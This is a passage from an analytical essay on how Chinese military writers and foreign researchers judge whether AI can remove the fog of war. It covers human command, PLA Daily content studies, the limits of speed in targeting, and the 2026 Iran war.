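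Despite the doctrine, a minority expected machines to replace people in command as war became too fast and complex for the human brain. One writer cited the 2016 defeat of the Go champion Lee Sedol by Google's program AlphaGo as a sign that AI would take people "out of the loop". Even Zhang and Meng, who reserve strategic judgement for humans, expect the art of command to become a resource that a system accumulates and improves. They conclude that the advantage will go to the side with the more advanced cognitive system, and no longer to the side with more experience.

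Lim's keyword search of about 57,000 PLA Daily articles from 2018 to 2026 found that the newspaper defended human command in operational language, about commanders and battlefields, more than 20 times as often as in the language of party control. This suggests that party doctrine may not be the only reason for the defense. But Lim cautions that the count measures wording, not purpose, and that a professional argument can serve a political end in the PLA. Officers also have an obvious interest in concluding that they are irreplaceable, since the argument can protect their standing.

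Lim also found that the message had stayed much the same since 2018. AI changed enormously in those years, so the message probably rests on something other than evidence about AI. It may rest on doctrine, or on accountability, because who answers for a decision does not depend on how capable the software is.

People can also believe that human intuition is indispensable in war without being taught Mao. The belief seems to be common among American officers, since War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, describes Andrew Hill and Steve Gerras as challenging the conventional wisdom by arguing against it in a 2024 series.

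An army could test the claim that people judge better than AI under uncertainty. It could run the same wargame many times with human commanders, with AI alone and with the two together, against an opponent free to lie, jam and change plans. Neither Zhu and Cai nor Zhang and Meng cite such a comparison. If AI alone won most of the games, the result would cast serious doubt on that claim but would not affect the argument from responsibility.

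## How widely the PLA accepts the argument, and how well it holds

Foreign researchers cannot poll Chinese officers about the fog of war, so they read what those officers publish. They have found plenty of caution about AI, but an officer can be cautious about AI without expecting uncertainty in war to last.

### What outside readers found

Koichiro Takagi, a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, read all of the articles on military theory that PLA Daily published in 2023, about 370 in total. In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Takagi (2025) reported that 132 of them mentioned military uses of AI. The writers' hopes for AI fell mainly into four areas: helping commanders decide (40 articles), uncrewed weapons (27), operations to influence how people think (14), and situational awareness, or knowing where everyone is and what is happening (10).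 The promise of a transparent battlefield concerns situational awareness, which drew the fewest articles of the four. Writers may have doubted that promise or taken it for granted.

Some hopes for AI were very high. One forecast was that AI would first improve human decisions, then draft whole operational plans, and finally dominate decisions from planning through combat. But articles from the same year warned of biased training data, accidental escalation and uncrewed weapons escaping control. Some also pointed out that enemies deceive by mixing true data with false and that armies struggle to tell them apart, which is a short version of the argument that the fog will last.

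Takagi concludes that the PLA is well aware of the dangers, including that its reforms could rest on an overestimate of AI. It is going ahead because its writers expect AI to create a new form of war and believe that first-class armies design wars while second-class armies respond to them. Takagi does not predict whether the reforms will succeed. He recalls that air-power theorists of the 1920s, led by the Italian Giulio Douhet, expected bombing alone to break an enemy's will, but that no country in the Second World War surrendered solely because of it.

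Chinese optimists compare the problems of conventional war to the manure from London's 300,000 horses in the early twentieth century, which looked insoluble until motor cars replaced the horses. They suggest that many of war's problems may lose their meaning in the same way. This could be true of overloaded staff officers, since software can relieve them of most of their reading. The comparison is poor for deception and surprise, because the enemy causes those problems and will still be there when the technology changes.

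A second study, *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) by Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), looked directly for doubts. Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022, then concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles. People at PLA institutions wrote 20 of these, and people in the defence industry wrote 16. They worried about keeping networks secure and communications working in a major war, about poor military data and sensors, and about weak standards and testing. Many also had misgivings about using untrustworthy AI in war at all, because it might hit civilians or friendly troops, or start or widen a war.

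Someone could hold most of these doubts and still believe in a transparent battlefield. An engineer who complains about the PLA's sensors may think that better ones would show everything. The worries about communications under attack are closer to the argument that fog will persist, since an enemy will keep attacking communications. Bresnick chose the 59 articles because they discussed obstacles, so they show what doubts Chinese experts raised but not how common those doubts are.

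Puranen and Kukkola (2025), in *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?*, compared Chinese and Russian military writing from January 2014 to October 2024. They grouped the writing on AI into themes, then reduced these to six Chinese and seven Russian "core assumptions". Both sides expected AI to revolutionise warfare and to favour whoever mastered it first. The Chinese writers were more visionary. They expected humans and machines to think together as a "hybrid intelligence" and armies to reorganise around swarms and temporary groupings. The Russians mostly fitted AI into older ideas about information warfare and deterrence, and gave it a supporting role in command.

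Lasting uncertainty is not among the six Chinese assumptions. This is some evidence that the argument is not central to Chinese thinking, but the method identifies assumptions that authors share, so it would tend to miss a minority view. People with a traditional outlook also do not always doubt AI's ability to deal with the fog of war. Some of the Russian authors claimed that AI can make decisions under significant uncertainty, when information is incomplete and the situation is changing.

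### What publications can show

Bresnick warns that the authors may not know about the PLA's latest or most secret systems, or may not be free to write about them. They may also censor themselves. Because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, he treated recommendations as veiled criticism. For example, he took advice to develop better sensors as a sign that the existing ones fall short. But the authors are unlikely to have set out to mislead foreign readers, because the journals are written in Chinese for other specialists.

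Because PLA Daily is an official newspaper, Lim treats its articles as evidence of what the institution has authorised, not of what officers privately believe. The number of articles insisting that a human commander must have the last word when forces use AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Over the same period, the number mentioning AI, intelligentization or uncrewed systems rose from 967 to 2,513, so the share insisting on this grew only from just under 5 per cent to about 6 per cent.

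Even this count does not measure support for the argument about fog, because a writer may want a human to answer for every decision and still expect that human to see the whole battlefield. Takagi, Bresnick, and Puranen and Kukkola did not count how many writers believe uncertainty will last either. Their work and the continuing debate that CNA found in earlier writings show that the argument has a recognised place in Chinese military discussion. Nobody has shown that most officers accept it or that it guides the PLA's plans.

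Researchers can get somewhat closer to what the PLA does by studying its textbooks and purchases. *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer, 2025) finds that the 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from China's National Defense University, made intelligentized warfare the dominant model of future conflict. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of requests for proposals, published in 2023 and 2024, in which the PLA sought AI for command, surveillance and targeting, among other uses. Semafor's *China's military unveils AI system for coordinating air strikes* (2026) reports that in August 2026 China unveiled an "intelligent strike planning system" that helps commanders and pilots rank targets and allocate resources.

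None of this contradicts the writers who expect uncertainty to last, because a military that expects uncertainty has good reason to buy tools that reduce it. Researchers could learn more from the PLA's purchases if they could compare its spending on gathering information with its spending on coping without it, including backup radios, decoys and exercises in which headquarters loses its data.

### Enthusiasm and caution side by side

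Bresnick quotes Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the Central Military Commission, calling intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to "overtake [competitors] on the curve", as a driver might pass a faster car at a bend. Puranen and Kukkola found the same hope among many Chinese scholars, who thought that moving first could let China challenge American dominance even if only a small part of its forces used AI. This hope requires only that China use AI better than its rivals do, even if the battlefield does not become transparent.

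Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng combine high expectations with a warning in *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, a January 2025 article in PLA Daily. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches human intelligence, and expect it to disrupt ideas about war far more than mechanization or informatization did. They compare earlier AI to cyberweapons, which many countries once expected too much from, but think AGI is different because it will also speed up science and technology.

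Rong and Hu then discuss the historian Geoffrey Blainey's theory that wars begin when the two sides misjudge each other's strength or will. Some scholars reason that if AGI makes such mistakes rarer, war may become rare too. Rong and Hu agree that AGI can prevent a great deal of miscalculation, but say it cannot eliminate all uncertainty, which they call one of war's defining characteristics. They add that because AGI is itself opaque and unpredictable, and nobody has experience of using it, it will surround people with an ever thicker "artificial intelligence fog". They also say that accurate intelligence may make leaders overconfident and tempt them into desperate gambles.

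The claim that uncertainty defines war nearly assumes the conclusion that AI cannot remove it. The other reasons are better because evidence could count against them. Armies will gain experience with advanced AI, and researchers may make it less opaque, so this "artificial intelligence fog" might thin. Users could still be overconfident after both improvements, since they have good reason to stop checking a system that is usually right.

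In April 2026 PLA Daily published a more confident article about the war that the United States and Israel had begun against Iran on 28 February. It called the war a "turning point" for AI-driven warfare, according to Liu Zhen's *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military* (2026). The commentary said that AI had for the first time been used throughout the cycle of operations, from analysing intelligence and identifying targets to planning and assessment. It urged the PLA to adopt the technology faster, and listed predicting enemy intent among AI's existing uses.

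The newspaper still went on publishing writers who argue that uncertainty will last and who regard the enemy's intentions as among the hardest things to know. Zhu Yelei and Cai Chao's warning about precise command appeared two months after the commentary, and the article about uncertainty in every link of the command chain followed in November. In *PLA Watch #18*, Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026) noticed a similar mixture that spring. PLA authors were writing more about AI and faster decisions, but some warned of a "Tacitus Trap", in which repeated errors or a lack of transparency would destroy trust in AI-assisted decisions and undermine the commanders who relied on them.

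InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site, reported that in August the head of the PLA's Army Engineering University also argued in the journal China Military Science for algorithms that create optimal plans and AI that automates decisions in real time. This is hard to reconcile with the advice in PLA Daily to settle for a satisfactory plan.

### AI in place of combat experience

The PLA has not fought a major conflict since its war with Vietnam in 1979, and some critics think it expects AI to make up for its lack of combat experience. The American Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (March 2025) describes detailed wargames, predictive models and algorithmic war planning as the PLA's substitute for fighting, and objects that simulations lack the chaos of real combat. The Indian Takshashila Institution's *What's so Intelligent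 About China's Warfare?* (2026) similarly finds that PLA writings often treat AI as a shortcut around missing experience, which may hide weaknesses in training and in cooperation between the services.

Lim found almost no support in PLA Daily for the idea that AI could take the place of weak commanders. This counts against the criticism less than it seems to, because Lim looked at who holds authority, while the critics are concerned with where an army gets its knowledge of war. A general can keep the final decision and still rely on a simulation for everything he knows about fighting.

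Takagi's reading supports the critics on that narrower question. One 2023 proposal was to train language models on ancient wars so that commanders could ask about similar cases before a battle. Another writer pointed to AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go by playing against itself without studying human games, and argued that AI could likewise predict future wars without learning from human experience of war.

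The AlphaZero comparison leaves out the fact that the rules of Go are fixed and fully known, so every practice game was a real game of Go. A simulated war is only as good as its designers' guesses about how frightened troops behave, how often equipment fails and what the enemy will try. A program could play a million such wars and learn only how to fight in a war that matches those guesses. The cautious writers in PLA Daily understand this problem well, so the criticism applies to some Chinese authors much more than to others.

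FPRI also claimed that AI cannot cope with unexpected tactics. That is less convincing now, because current models adapt to new problems far better than those of early 2025 did. Heavy use of AI also does not prove that an army is hiding its inexperience, since American forces have fought repeatedly since 1979 and still relied on AI extensively in Iran.

FPRI's other objection, that subordinates filter bad news before it reaches China's leaders, is more serious. AI systems trained on subordinates' reports would learn from the filtered version. Lim found about 340 articles in PLA Daily linking AI to training data or data quality. The newspaper also discusses fabricated data, and at the end of 2025 the Central Military Commission issued rules against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results". But Lim found no article connecting the data that military AI depends on with the pressure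 to exaggerate that the purges put on officers. The writers may not see the connection, or they may be unable to publish it.

The omission matters because commanders can be uncertain about their own forces as well as the enemy's. If a brigade reports that 90 of its 100 vehicles are ready when only 60 are, software that relies on the report will plan an attack with vehicles that cannot move, even if the enemy uses no decoys. As Lim acknowledges, this problem affects systems that work mainly from radar or camera data much less. It is worst in the planning tools that would have to make up for weak commanders.

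### An advantage does not require a clear view

An optimist can accept the arguments about decoys, bad data and unpredictable enemies and still expect the relative advantage that Li Minghai promised in 2019. Puranen and Kukkola found that a similar idea, "supremacy of intelligence" (制智权), is central to Chinese thinking. It means having better algorithms and data than the enemy, acting on information faster, and disrupting the enemy's thinking.

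Two civilian scholars, Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2020), explained in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Technology on the Form of War* how AI could produce such an advantage at each stage of the OODA loop. AI collects and sorts information faster, builds a better picture from it and shortens the decision, which they considered the slowest stage because it still depended on people such as fighter pilots. Uncrewed systems can then act on the decision at once. If one side completes the loop much faster, the other side's whole system may collapse, because by the time it makes each decision, the situation has already changed.

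Germany's victory over France in 1940 shows that an army can win this way without a transparent battlefield. Takagi recounts that the French had more and better tanks than the Germans, but used them to support infantry and could not respond to the armoured attack through the Ardennes. The objection is so strong because the claim that the fog will not lift may be true without helping a commander predict who will win.

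The best reply is that opponents adapt. In an invented example, a mobile missile launcher stays at each firing site for 40 minutes, so an attacker who needs an hour to find and strike it will miss. If AI cuts the hour to 20 minutes, the attacker starts to hit launchers, until the surviving crews learn to leave after 15 minutes. The attacker can then no longer hit them but still benefits, because crews in such a hurry probably fire fewer missiles. Adaptation therefore reduces an advantage more often than it eliminates it. It also takes time, and an opponent can be defeated before it adapts, as France was in 1940.

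Jia and Wang themselves saw limits to what speed can achieve. Software can process only what sensors detect, so even the best algorithm is useless if the sensors receive no signal. They doubted that drones could find every missile launcher hidden in mountain tunnels deep inside a large country. They also expected that big radars, airfields and command centres would remain indispensable for physical reasons, and that AI would make them easier to destroy. If both sides can destroy these sites, the army that sees the battlefield better may lose that advantage in the first days of a war.

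For these reasons Jia and Wang called AI an "enabler" of informatized warfare and denied that it was a new generation of war. They based this judgment partly on the AI of 2020, which they thought was suited to tasks with clear rules, such as board games and image recognition. Today's models do much more, and Jia and Wang allowed for sudden breakthroughs, but their points about tunnels and radars do not depend on how capable the software is.

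Speed can also multiply errors when a fault repeats until someone notices it. The share of strikes that go wrong stays the same, but a faster army makes more strikes before the fault is found. The number of wrong strikes is roughly the number of strikes per day, times the share affected, times the days until discovery. If 1 per cent of the entries in a target list are out of date and people need three days to notice, an army making 100 strikes a day will hit three wrong targets, and one making 1,000 will hit thirty. To hit only three, the faster army must cut the share of bad entries to 0.1 per cent or find the fault in about seven hours. AI could help with both, for example by comparing each entry with a recent photograph, but only if commanders use some of the time it saves for checking.

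### What the Iran war adds

American forces hit 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 in the first week, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, called this nearly "double the scale" of the opening attack on Iraq in 2003. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that US forces used the Maven Smart System, a program that merges data and supports decisions, to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. According to CSET, a team of 20 had used Maven in a demonstration some years earlier to do targeting work that took 2,000 people in 2003.

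This is strong evidence that AI can speed up targeting on a very large scale, whether or not PLA Daily was right to call the war a turning point. SETA's *The Iran Case and Evolution of AI in Battlefield Operations* disputes the label "first AI war" and describes the campaign as a more intensive version of methods armed forces had already tried elsewhere.

The figures provide much less evidence about fog, because a count of targets hit does not show how many were decoys, how many important targets the software missed, or whether anyone foresaw Iran's next decision. Iran was also far weaker than the United States, so the war could not show what happens when two sides with comparable AI deceive and jam each other, the case most relevant to a war between China and the United States.

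Rapid targeting also did not end the war quickly. By 20 June, more than three months after the first strikes, the two governments had reportedly agreed to stop fighting and reopen the Strait of Hormuz, but China Military's *Behind gunfire and bloodshed* (2026) reported no substantial progress. This is weaker evidence that the fog of war persists than it may appear, because a government can understand its enemy's position perfectly and still fail to make it give in.

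On the first day of the war, a strike hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 170 people, mostly students. Klare cites a New York Times report that an ongoing US investigation had found the United States responsible. This finding does not establish that AI chose the school or that slower planning would have spared it. The strike will support the warning about speed and error if investigators trace it to an outdated entry in a target list, but if a weapon went astray, it will be an example of what Clausewitz called friction.
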